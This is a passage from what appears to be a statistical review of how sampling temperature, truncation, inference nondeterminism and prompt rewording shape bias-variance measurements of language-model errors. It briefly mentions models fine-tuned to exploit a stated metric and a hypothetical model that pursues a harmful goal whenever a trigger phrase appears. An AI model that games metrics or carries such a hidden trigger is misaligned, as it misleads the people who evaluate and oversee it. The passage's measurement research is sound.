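A token that is twice as likely as another at *T* = 1 is four times as likely at *T* = 0.5 and about 1.4 times as likely at *T* = 2. Setting *T* = 0 would mean dividing by zero, so the software instead always picks the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding.

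### One distribution at three temperatures

The table applies the formula to the distribution from the zero-one section, with shares of 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C.

| | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of A, B, C | 0.658, 0.237, 0.105 | 0.500, 0.300, 0.200 | 0.415, 0.322, 0.263 |
| Entropy | 0.85 | 1.03 | 1.08 |
| Brier variance | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| **A correct:** Brier error | 0.68 | 1.00 | 1.17 |
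| Variance share (Brier) | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Variance share (KL, letters) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| **B correct:** Brier error | 1.53 | 1.40 | 1.36 |
| Variance share (Brier) | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Variance share (KL, letters) | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.86 |

Raising the temperature increases the variance whichever option is correct, but the error can grow or shrink depending on the answer key. If A is correct, a flatter distribution takes probability away from the correct answer, and the error grows faster than the variance, so the Brier share falls. The Brier share rises if B is correct, because the flatter distribution gives B more probability and the error shrinks while the variance grows. In both cases, the Brier share approaches 0.5 at very high temperatures, which is the value for a model that picks an option at random. The KL share stays near 1 when A is correct because A is the modal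 answer at any temperature.

Temperature does not change which option is most likely for a one-token answer to a fixed prompt. The zero-one bias is therefore the same at every temperature above zero, and only the zero-one variance changes.

Over a set of questions, whether error-incoherence rises or falls with temperature depends on how often the modal answer is correct. Suppose two models answer ten questions, each with the distribution in the table. A is correct on nine questions for the first model and on one for the second, and B is correct on the rest. At *T* = 0.5, the Brier version of error-incoherence is 0.65 for the first model and 0.35 for the second. At *T* = 2, the values are 0.55 and 0.49, so most of the gap has disappeared.

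Temperature can also change which of two questions has the more variable answers. At *T* = 1, a question whose five answers have shares of 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 has an entropy of 1.23, and a question with two equally likely answers has an entropy of 0.69. At *T* = 0.5, the first question's entropy falls to 0.46 and the second's stays at 0.69.

Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps the *k* most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. At *T* = 0.7, the shares in the table become 0.57, 0.28 and 0.15. If the software then applies a top-p of 0.8, it removes C, and the Brier variance falls from 0.57 to 0.44. If C is the correct answer, the model can no longer give it. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, notes that the order of temperature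 and truncation matters for top-p, and that the popular program llama.cpp truncates first by default.

### When the model reasons before it answers

The one-token formula doesn't apply to the final answer when a model writes out its reasoning first, because the temperature then also affects every token of the reasoning. Suppose a model begins with one of three approaches, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The first always leads to answer A and the other two always lead to B, so at *T* = 1 the model answers B 60% of the time. At *T* = 0.5, B's share falls to 53%, and at zero the model always takes the first approach and answers A. The formula would instead give B a share of 69% at *T* = 0.5 and 100% as the temperature approaches zero. If B is correct, lowering the temperature from 1 to zero changes the zero-one bias from 0 to 1.

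Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, warns that greedy decoding over a long chain of reasoning can lock in early choices that don't reflect the wider distribution of answers. Finding the answer distribution after reasoning requires sampling complete responses at the temperature in question.

High temperatures can also stop a model from answering at all. La Rosa tested 13 open models, with their built-in thinking modes off, on school mathematics problems and on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option questions. The prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning. Between *T* = 0.7 and *T* = 1.3, six of the models lost 17 to 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, and the other seven lost at most 10. In those six models, the share of responses that hit the length limit or contained no readable answer rose by 26 to 78 points, while the share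 with a wrong answer did not rise. (The main test used only 50 MMLU-Pro questions, all about business, but the much larger drop for Llama 3.1 also appeared on 50 questions from all 14 subjects.)

How a researcher scores missing answers can then determine the result. Suppose a model answers a four-option question correctly on 20% of runs and gives no answer on the rest. If "no answer" counts as a fifth option, variance is 25% of the KL error. If the researcher instead records equal probabilities for the four options, as Hägele and colleagues did for unreadable answers, variance is 99% of the error. Equal probabilities don't rule out any option, so the few correct answers almost completely determine the geometric mean. Under the Brier score, variance is 20% of the error with either method.

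Recent temperature sweeps that involve reasoning mostly report accuracy rather than spread. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports 49, 50, 50 and 46 correct answers out of 156 at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, combined across several prompting and reasoning settings. The paper interprets this as a benefit of moderate temperatures, but a difference of one to four answers could easily be chance. La Rosa found a 10-point drop for Qwen3-8B with thinking turned on, but used only 25 questions. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) tested six models at eleven evenly spaced temperatures from 0 to 1, plus 0.05. Two Gemma 4 models hardly changed, while the others became less accurate at higher temperatures when they answered without reasoning.

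Temperature can also affect the length of the reasoning. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared greedy decoding with *T* = 0.6 in two configurations of 60 problems each. Accuracy changed by less than 7 points, but Llama 3.1 8B wrote 15% to 20% more reasoning under sampling. The Hot Mess study groups questions by reasoning length, so changing the temperature could alter both which questions fall in each group and the variance within each group.

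*Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026) measured spread by having Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite apply rules to 100 disputed cases and either approve or remove each item, with 1,000 runs per case at each of four temperatures. The study ranked the cases by how much the model's citations varied. The rankings at *T* = 0.1 and *T* = 1 had a correlation of 0.878, so the order of the cases changed little despite the tenfold difference in temperature. At *T* = 0.1, the model made the same decision in all 1,000 runs of each case, so a decomposition of the decisions alone would have found no variance, but its reasoning was still moderately or highly unstable on half of the cases.

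### A political questionnaire from *T* = 0 to *T* = 2

*Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) shows how the spread changes when the temperature falls. The researchers gave the Political Compass Test to eight open models: Gemma 3 with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion. The test has 62 statements, each with four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and converts the answers into an economic and a social coordinate, each between −10 and +10. No position is correct, so bias is undefined and only the variance of the results can be measured.

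The test's owners don't publish the scoring rule, so the team submitted 372 sets of random answers to the website and fitted a linear rule to the scores. On the 50 sets held back for checking, the fitted rule's typical error was about 0.003 points. It uses 18 statements for the economic coordinate and 43 for the social one, and ignores the last.

Each model took the test in six roles: with no assigned role, as a centrist, and as a supporter of each of the four corners of the compass. For every combination of model, role and numerical precision, the team used 300 prompt variants, which differed in language (14 in all), instructions, answer format and option order. Each combination produced 18,600 answer distributions. For this part of the study, the team read the model's probabilities for the four answer tokens directly instead of sampling answers, so the one-token formula applies exactly.

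Debevc and colleagues separate "response entropy", the spread of a model's answers to one prompt, from "prompt sensitivity", the spread between the average results for different prompts. Despite its name, their response entropy is calculated from a variance. They measured both from *T* = 0 to *T* = 2 for the four largest models. As temperature rose, response entropy increased and prompt sensitivity decreased, while the total spread stayed roughly flat.

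Suppose, for example, that a model has a 0.6 probability of agreeing with a statement under one prompt and a 0.4 probability under another. In the table, "agree" counts as 1 and "disagree" as 0.

| Temperature | Chance of "agree", by prompt | Variance within prompts | Variance between prompts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.000 | 0.250 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.69, 0.31 | 0.213 | 0.037 | 0.25 |
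| 1 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.240 | 0.010 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.247 | 0.003 | 0.25 |

At *T* = 0, the model seems completely certain under each prompt, but its answer depends on the prompt. The total stays constant because the two prompts lead to opposite answers. If the probabilities of "agree" were 0.8 and 0.6, both prompts would produce "agree" at *T* = 0, and the total would fall from 0.21 at *T* = 1 to zero. The flat totals in the study therefore suggest that rewording the prompt often changed the models' most likely answers. Adding up the answers across statements may also contribute, because a prompt that shifts many answers in one direction moves the coordinate further than independent changes would.

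The exchange was much stronger in Qwen3 than in Gemma 3, whose curves were relatively flat. Debevc and colleagues suggest that Gemma's later training made it overconfident. Temperature has little effect when a model puts nearly all the probability on one option. If there are two options and one has a probability of 0.999 at *T* = 1, it still has 0.97 at *T* = 2. In Qwen3, greedy decoding raised prompt sensitivity on the social axis above that on the economic axis, whereas at *T* = 1 it was higher on the economic axis.

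The team treats the distance between the roles' average positions as its signal. This distance shrank steadily as the temperature rose, so it must be largest at *T* = 0. Yet the team recommends *T* = 1 partly on the grounds that it maximises the signal. Its other reason, that *T* = 1 avoids inflating prompt sensitivity, is better.

The exchange matters for the Hot Mess study because its 30 answers come from ten prompts on GPQA and from a single prompt on the safety questions. In the example above, repeating only the first prompt gives a variance of 0.24 at *T* = 1 and 0 at *T* = 0, while pooling answers from both prompts gives 0.25 at either temperature. Lowering the temperature could therefore nearly eliminate the measured variance on one benchmark and hardly change it on another. The sweep used only direct answers, so it is an open question whether this also happens after a chain of reasoning.

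Average scores can hide the exchange completely. In the example, the average chance of "agree" is 0.5 at every temperature. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, found no significant difference between *T* = 0 and the vendors' recommended temperatures for any of eleven models. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 marked physics answers without a reference solution at *T* = 0, 0.4 and 0.8, and its average error stayed between 0.185 and 0.197. Neither result implies that single answers vary by the same amount at each temperature.

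### Variance at temperature zero

Greedy decoding should give the same answer to the same prompt every time, but in practice it often doesn't. Computers round the results of additions, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*). According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), which draws on work by He and Thinking Machines Lab, rounding is only part of the explanation, because the same calculation on inputs of the same shape can be fully repeatable. A server usually processes several users' requests together as a batch, and a different batch size can change the order of the additions, so a model's answer can depend on how many other requests the server is handling.

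Some variation remains even when requests run one at a time. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) studied prefix caching, in which a server stores its work on the beginning of a prompt and reuses it later. This reuse changes how many tokens the model processes in one pass, which changes the arithmetic. The paper also cites a study in which benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the software running the model changed, but that difference would not add variance to a study that uses one system throughout. Messing cites a more relevant measurement by Yuan and colleagues, in which accuracy at temperature zero had a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points.

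*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured noise in token probabilities on several types of processor. The noise was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. Under greedy decoding, noise matters only when it changes which token ranks first. This happens mostly when the top tokens have nearly equal probabilities, and long reasoning contains more of these near-ties. If noise changed one token in every 2,000, a chain of 5,000 tokens would have a 92% chance of containing at least one changed token, though the final answer might still be the same. Variance at temperature zero therefore depends on the server and its workload as well as the model.

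For the synthetic task in the Hot Mess study, Hägele and colleagues ran small networks with greedy decoding, so repeated runs from one starting point should follow the same path towards the minimum. All the variance comes from differences between starting points, which makes it closer to prompt sensitivity than to response entropy.

This choice affects what counts as bias. Suppose a network always stops one unit short of the minimum, and the starting points are spaced evenly around it. The final points are then also spaced evenly around the minimum, so their mean is at the minimum. The decomposition therefore assigns all the error to variance, although the network fails in the same way on every path.

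### Decoding settings in the studies

The table lists the settings for the main studies discussed so far.

| Study | Model or task | Decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Hägele and colleagues | Qwen3 | *T* = 0.6, top-p 0.95, top-k 20 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini | No temperature stated; several reasoning budgets |
| | Synthetic task | Greedy |
| Graham and colleagues | Chat models and fine-tunes | Mostly the provider's default settings |
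| Piratla and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Default settings and *T* = 0 |
| Debevc and colleagues, direct answers | Gemma 3 and Qwen3 | No sampling; main results at *T* = 1 |
| Same study, written answers | Gemma 3 | *T* = 1, top-p 0.95, top-k 64 |
| | Qwen3, thinking off | *T* = 0.7, top-p 0.80, top-k 20 |
| | Qwen3, thinking on | *T* = 0.6, top-p 0.95, top-k 20 |

Default temperatures also differ. La Rosa lists 0.6 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.8 for llama.cpp, and 1 for the OpenAI and Anthropic APIs.

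These differences rule out a direct comparison of error-incoherence between Qwen3 and the commercial models. If the commercial models ran at *T* = 1, temperature alone could create a gap. For the distribution of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 with B correct, the KL share rises from 0.53 at *T* = 0.6 to 0.71 at *T* = 1. With A correct, the Brier share falls from 0.70 to 0.62 over the same range.

Sampling settings also make it harder to tell whether reasoning makes a model more consistent. When Debevc and colleagues asked for written answers, Qwen3's social coordinate varied less across prompts when thinking was on than when it was off, in all 24 combinations of model and role. The median ratio of the standard deviations, thinking on to thinking off, was 0.56. But the thinking runs also had a lower temperature, a higher top-p and twice the token limit, so the team attributes the difference to the whole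 set-up, not to reasoning alone.

Comparisons within one model family at fixed settings are safer, but the same temperature can still affect similar models differently. Hermes 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B started from the same base model and differ only in their later training. La Rosa found that raising *T* from 0.7 to 1.3 lowered Hermes's MMLU-Pro score by 19 points and Llama's by 38. The Hot Mess results for Qwen3 compare sizes at a single temperature. Repeating them at two or three temperatures would show whether the trend with size depends on temperature.

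## How rewording the prompt changes bias and variance

Suppose a model answers a question correctly on 90% of runs with a good wording and on 10% of runs with a bad one. In the table, a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and the target is 1.

| | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good wording | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Bad wording | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
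| Average of the two, each analysed separately | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| All answers pooled | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The last two rows describe the same answers, so the total error is the same. But variance makes up 18% of the error if the researcher holds the wording fixed, and 50% if they pool the wordings.

### The law of total variance

Let *Y* be the result of one run, *V* the wording, $m_V$ the mean result for that wording and *m* the mean over all runs. Then

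$$Y - m = (Y - m_V) + (m_V - m).$$

Now square both sides and average. Within one wording, $m_V - m$ is constant and $Y - m_V$ averages to zero, so the product of the two drops out:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = E[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid V)] + \mathrm{Var}(m_V).$$

This is the law of total variance. The first term on the right is the average variance within a wording, and the second is the variance between wordings. In the example, the means of 0.9 and 0.1 are each 0.4 from the overall mean, so the total variance is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25.

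The squared bias splits in a similar way. If *y* is the target, then

$$E[(m_V-y)^2] = (m-y)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(m_V),$$

or 0.41 = 0.25 + 0.16. The variance between wordings therefore belongs to the squared bias when the wording is fixed, and to the variance when the wordings are pooled. For a given set of answers, pooling can raise the variance share under squared error but never lower it.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) variance follows the same law, with each wording's normalised geometric mean in place of $m_V$. The effect can be much larger for letter answers. For a question with two options, pooling raises the KL variance share from 0.20 to 0.95.

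Entropy has a counterpart of the law:

$$H(Y) = H(Y\mid V) + I(Y;V).$$

Here *H*(*Y* | *V*) is the average entropy within a wording. The mutual information *I*(*Y*; *V*) measures how much knowing the wording reduces uncertainty about the answer. In the example, 0.693 = 0.325 + 0.368, so the wording accounts for 53% of the entropy, compared with 64% of the variance.

Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, apply both laws to paraphrased questions and extend the variance version to embeddings by summing the variances of all the positions. They report that sampling answers across paraphrases made the spread a better predictor of errors without reducing accuracy. Their "prompt sensitivity ratio" is the between-wording part divided by the total, which is 0.64 in the example. They add 0.0001 to the numerator and 0.0002 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. A model that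 gives the same answer to every paraphrase on every run therefore gets a ratio of 0.5, which could be mistaken for considerable sensitivity.

### Few-shot contexts in the Hot Mess study

Hägele and colleagues pooled ten few-shot contexts, with three answers each, on GPQA and MMLU, but repeated a single prompt on the safety questions and SWE-bench. If the model in the example behaved the same way with two few-shot contexts on GPQA, the pooled analysis would give a variance share of 0.50 under squared error. On a task with a single prompt, the share would be 0.90 or 0.10, depending on which prompt the researchers chose. Across many such questions, each with one randomly chosen prompt, the overall share would be 0.18.

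Higher error-incoherence on GPQA than on SWE-bench is therefore only weak evidence that a model's errors are less consistent in science than in coding. The same problem affects GPQA comparisons of Qwen3, which had ten contexts, with Gemma 3 and Llama 3, which had no worked examples.

The coding results also depend on the agent's harness (its system prompt, tools and control loop), which stayed fixed. Messing treats harnesses as prompt variants in a reanalysis of 22,198 trials of 17 models under six harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The effect of a harness on a particular model's score had a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. In a study with a single harness, any failures that the harness reliably causes count as bias.

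Pooling is less of a problem for the finding that error-incoherence rises with reasoning length, because the rise also appeared on SWE-bench and some of the safety questions, where the prompt did not change. But on GPQA, the worked examples might matter more on questions that need long reasoning. One could check this with the existing data by computing the variance within each context and multiplying it by 3/2 to correct for having only three answers per context.

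Hägele and colleagues reported how many GPQA questions had answers that changed at least once, separately for resampling and for changes of context. To count changes across contexts, they compared the majority answer from each context. With three answers per context, these majorities often differ even if the context has no effect. Suppose a model chooses A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4 in every context. The majority of three answers is B 35% of the time, so the majorities from ten contexts disagree on about 99% of such questions. Even with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, they disagree on 25%.

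Whether to pool answers across wordings depends on the purpose. Someone who repeatedly sends the bad wording will get mostly wrong answers, and a majority vote won't help. A company whose customers use both wordings will see the pooled distribution. The choice also matters for the Hot Mess study's original question. If a model pursued a harmful goal whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase, its errors would be entirely bias on a single prompt containing that phrase, but would look partly or mostly like variance in a pool of varied prompts.

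### From prompt formats to typos

Much of the concern about prompt wording goes back to *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, by Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023). They kept the instructions and worked examples the same and changed only the formatting, such as capital letters, spaces, separators and the style of option labels. On 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with ten random formats per task, the median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points of accuracy. The largest gap for LLaMA-2-13B was 76 points, and the median gap for GPT-3.5 was 6.4 points.

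A format that worked well for one model often did not work well for another. When LLaMA-2-13B and the larger LLaMA-2-70B differed by at least 2 points under one format, the lower-scoring model led by at least 2 points under another format 14% of the time. These models are now old. Also, the gap between the best and worst formats is not a variance, because it tends to grow as researchers try more formats.

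*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and measured variance directly. The researchers altered questions from eight benchmarks with typos, split or merged words, extra spaces, added context and paraphrases, and padded prompts with spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at both ends. The size of the effect depended heavily on the type of change. The table gives the accuracy lost to the worst change in each group, in percentage points, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

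| Model | Typos and other word-level changes | Padding | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

A single change to the prompt altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. Step-by-step reasoning only slightly reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss from three of the word-level changes, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

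Romanou and colleagues then applied the law of total variance to the right-or-wrong results, this time conditioning on the question. This splits the total variance into variance between questions, which reflects their difficulty, and variance within each question, which reflects the changes to its prompt. They define brittleness as the within-question share of the total. Brittleness was about half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. It was over half on GPQA and MMLU, the benchmarks for which the Hot Mess study pooled contexts.

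This share has a different denominator from error-incoherence. Let $p_i$ be the share of correct results on question *i* and $\bar p$ the average over questions. On one benchmark,

$$\text{brittleness} = \frac{E[p_i(1-p_i)]}{\bar p(1-\bar p)} = \frac{\text{error-incoherence}}{\bar p},$$

where error-incoherence is the pass-or-fail version used for unit tests. A brittleness of 0.5 at an accuracy of 70% corresponds to an error-incoherence of 0.35.

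Romanou and colleagues ran each altered prompt only once, so their brittleness estimate includes ordinary sampling noise, and they call it an upper bound for that reason. In the extreme case, a model that ignores the prompt and answers every question correctly half the time at random would have a brittleness of 1. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) applies the same law to repeated answers to unchanged questions, so its within-question variance contains only sampling noise.

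*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures sampling spread over ten runs of one wording and, in a separate experiment, wording spread over 30 variants at temperature zero. Lowering the temperature can move spread from sampling to wording, so the measured wording spread may overstate how much wording matters at ordinary settings, and the two variances need not add up to the variance of any one set of answers.

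### Three framings of twenty questions

Graham and colleagues repeated each wording often enough to separate bias from variance. They asked 20 short questions, almost all factual, each with a neutral wording and with two framings that should not affect the answer. For example, when the question was whether driving barefoot is illegal in the United States, the user offered a tip in one framing and made a threat in the other. When it was whether goldfish have three-second memories, the user either praised or blamed the model.

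The team sampled each version 20 times, then shuffled the 60 answers and gave them to the judge from their 175-question study. The judge saw only the neutral question and sorted the answers into compatible positions. Graham and colleagues split the entropy of these positions into the mutual information between position and framing, which they call "directed incoherence", and the average entropy within a framing, which they call "undirected".

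The average entropy was below 0.08 nats for every frontier chat model. Each of them kept to one position across all 60 answers on at least 17 of the 20 questions, and half did so on all 20. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.54 nats when fine-tuned on insecure code and 0.64 when fine-tuned on examples of exploiting a stated metric instead of doing the task. Neither fine-tuned version kept to one position on any question.

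Where answers varied appreciably, the variation within framings was several times the variation between them. Most of the fine-tuned models' contradictions therefore appear even when the prompt stays the same. If the framing had fully determined the answers, with one framing always producing "yes" and the other two always producing "no", the entropy would have been 0.64 nats, all of it between framings.

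The estimates have a small bias in the other direction, because small samples tend to exaggerate the part of the entropy tied to the framing. For example, if just one answer in 60 disagrees with the rest, the total entropy is 0.085 nats, of which 0.066 is within framings and 0.019 is tied to the framing, although one stray answer is no evidence of a framing effect. This bias makes the result for the fine-tuned models more convincing. For the frontier models, the total spread is too small to support much of a conclusion about its source.

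Graham and colleagues ran the judge only once on these answers and describe the experiment as a consistency check. The experiment also covers only a narrow kind of rewording, since a tip or a threat doesn't make the question itself harder to read the way Brittlebench's typos can.

### Variance in a score and variance in an answer

On MMLU, Messing found a much smaller effect of wording than Romanou and colleagues did. The experiment crossed 200 questions with four wordings, three models and three temperatures, and repeated every combination eight times. Messing fitted a mixed model, which describes each result as an overall mean plus separate random or fixed effects:

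$$\text{result} = \text{mean} + \text{item} + \text{prompt} + (\text{item}\times\text{prompt}) + \dots + \text{replication}.$$

The item effect is a question's difficulty, and the prompt effect is how much a wording helps or hurts on average. The item × prompt interaction is how much a wording helps or hurts on a particular question. Replication is the noise between identical calls, and the omitted terms cover temperature, the choice of model and their interactions. Differences between questions in the same subject accounted for 72.2% of the variance, and differences between subjects accounted for 7.7%. The three prompt terms together accounted for only 2.7%. Accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across the wordings.

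These percentages describe the variance of the *average score*, while Romanou and colleagues describe the variance of single results. Averaging reduces the components by different amounts. With 200 questions and four wordings, it divides the item variance by 200 and the item × prompt variance by 800. If both were 0.10 for single answers, the item variance would be four times as large as the item × prompt variance in the average score. Replication noise shrinks even more because it is also averaged over repeated calls.

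The effects of rewording on individual questions can also cancel out in the average. Suppose a model answers half of the questions correctly 90% of the time with wording 1 and 10% of the time with wording 2, and the reverse for the other half. Its average accuracy is 50% with either wording, so the prompt effect is zero. Yet the variance between wordings is 0.16 for every question, the same as in the example at the start of this section. A stable benchmark score therefore does not show that the answers are stable, which matters because a bias-variance decomposition depends on the answers.

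Messing also decomposed the safety ratings that three language models, acting as judges, gave to 141 responses from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, under several wordings of the instructions. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average rating, and disagreements between judges about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. The average effect of wording accounted for less than 0.5%, but the interaction between prompt and judge accounted for 12.4%, so rewording the instructions shifted different judges' ratings in different directions. This matters for free-text decompositions, which usually rely on one judge with one set of instructions.

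### Rewording noise and persistent inconsistency

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, separates errors that come and go with the wording from those that remain, without needing the correct answer. The study tests whether a model's probabilities obey the law of total probability:

$$P(X) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(X\mid z).$$

In one item, the model receives reports about whether a textile plant will close, along with the track records of the newspapers that published them. In separate calls, it estimates the probability of closure, the probability that one newspaper is careful, and the probability of closure if that newspaper is careful or careless. For the correct values, the probability of closure equals the weighted average of the two conditional probabilities: 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. The residual is the difference in log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), between the model's direct answer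 and the answer computed from its other probabilities. Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

Seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts. For 83 of the consistency tests, Potash used three wordings that began "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". Let $r_{ik}$ be the residual for test *i* with wording *k*, and $\bar r_i$ its average over the wordings. The estimates are

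$$\text{noise}^2 = \frac1n\sum_i \mathrm{Var}_k(r_{ik}), \qquad \text{persistent}^2 = \frac1n\sum_i \bar r_i^2 - \frac{\text{noise}^2}{3}.$$

The subtraction removes the noise that remains after averaging three wordings. (If the result is negative, Potash sets it to zero.)

This is a bias-variance decomposition with a target of zero. The persistent part corresponds to bias, although it measures disagreement with the model's own answers instead of with the truth. The table's last column is noise² / (noise² + persistent²), calculated from Potash's rounded figures.

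| Model | Average size of residual | Rewording noise | Persistent inconsistency | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.96 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.77 |

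GLM and Gemini have the same average residual and similar noise, but Gemini's persistent part is more than twice as large as GLM's. Averaging over several wordings would remove most of GLM's inconsistency and leave more of Gemini's. The estimates are rough, and the 95% intervals for the persistent part overlap (0 to 0.25 for GLM and 0.10 to 0.40 for Gemini).

Potash made one call per wording, so the noise column, like brittleness, includes ordinary sampling noise. The "persistent" residuals were stable across only three very similar openings, so a more drastic rewording might change some of them.

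Potash ran a small test of whether longer reasoning is linked to more variable errors. Among three wordings of the same question, those that led to more reasoning did not have clearly larger or smaller residuals. The correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.13, and every 95% interval included zero. Hägele and colleagues found higher error-incoherence in the longer half of the answers to each question. The two results are compatible because Potash measured consistency between related probabilities, not the spread of answers to one question.

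### When a rewording changes the question

These calculations all assume that the correct answer stays the same when the prompt is reworded. Suppose a careless edit removes "not" from "Which of these animals is not a mammal?" and the researcher keeps the original answer key. A model that answers both versions correctly will be marked right on every run of the original and wrong on every run of the edited version, so pooling the two gives an error of 0.5 and a variance share of 0.5.

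Romanou and colleagues checked for this problem. They accept a change if it leaves the expected answer the same and removes no information needed to reach it. Three expert annotators and a language model reviewed samples of the riskiest changes for damaged negations, formulas and scientific terms. The changes preserved all crucial information in 99.8% of the judged cases. But a change that preserves the answer can still make the question harder. The default typo setting gives every word a 50% chance of an error, which produces far more errors than most users would make.

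They also report an average cosine similarity of 0.962 between the embeddings of original and altered questions. This adds little evidence that the altered questions kept their meaning, because embeddings can be even closer when a single changed word reverses the meaning or alters the key fact.

Messing's stricter rule requires every wording to keep the same task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. One MMLU wording broke the rule by leaving out the instruction to answer with a letter. The models wrote longer responses, and many were cut off before reaching an answer. Messing excluded this wording. Including it and scoring the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the prompt terms' share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%.

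For open-ended tasks, it is harder to tell which prompt changes should leave the answer unchanged. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) compared ten prompting strategies on 12 models. The prompt explained 36% of the variance in the ideas' originality, and repeated sampling from the same model and prompt explained 11%. For the number of ideas, repeated sampling explained 34%, while the prompt and its interaction with the model together explained about 15%. A prompt that produces more original ideas may have changed the task, in which case the 36% partly measures how well the models followed instructions.

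Some framings in Graham and colleagues' experiment are more relevant to the answer than others. A tip has no bearing on whether driving barefoot is legal. But for the claim that sugar makes children hyperactive, one framing cites a pediatrician and another a random blog, and an unsure model could reasonably give the pediatrician more weight. Clarifying an ambiguous prompt may also change the answer for a good reason. Reporting the variance within and between wordings separately would let readers who reject a rewording leave it out and recompute both parts.

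## Predicting answer spread from a model's hidden states

A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to predict a quantity from a model's hidden states. If a probe predicts how much a model's answers will vary, the hidden states contain information about that variation. But the model may not use this information to produce its answers, and the probe may have learned a different quantity that correlates with variation.

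### Four quantities to predict

For a single question, a probe could predict the spread of the repeated answers, whether the modal answer is correct, the chance that a given run is wrong, or the variance share (variance divided by error). The table gives all four for three questions whose correct answer is A, using the Brier variance as the spread. Questions 2 and 3 have the same answer distributions as the steady and scattering models from the first section.

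| Question | Shares of A, B, C, D | Spread | Modal answer | Chance of error | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70, 0.30, 0, 0 | 0.42 | Correct | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.30, 0.70, 0, 0 | 0.42 | Wrong | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.30, 0.25, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.745 | Correct | 0.70 | 0.53 |

A probe that predicts the spread perfectly gives questions 1 and 2 the same score, although the model is usually right on one and usually wrong on the other. A perfect probe for the modal answer can't distinguish questions 1 and 3, and one for the chance of error can't distinguish questions 2 and 3. The variance share differs across all three questions, but it can be the same on questions with different spreads. It is 0.5 when a model splits its answers evenly between A and B (spread 0.5) and also when it picks among all four options at random (spread 0.75).

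Spread is the only one of the four values that does not depend on the answer key. If the key for question 2 changed from A to B, the spread would stay at 0.42 and the other three values would become those of question 1. The variance share is a particularly poor training label because it is close to 1 whenever the modal answer is correct, as Graham and colleagues showed for letter answers under the KL measure.

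### Semantic entropy probes

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict semantic entropy, the entropy of a model's answers after grouping them by meaning. Measuring semantic entropy directly takes about ten answers per question, while a probe needs the hidden states from only one answer.

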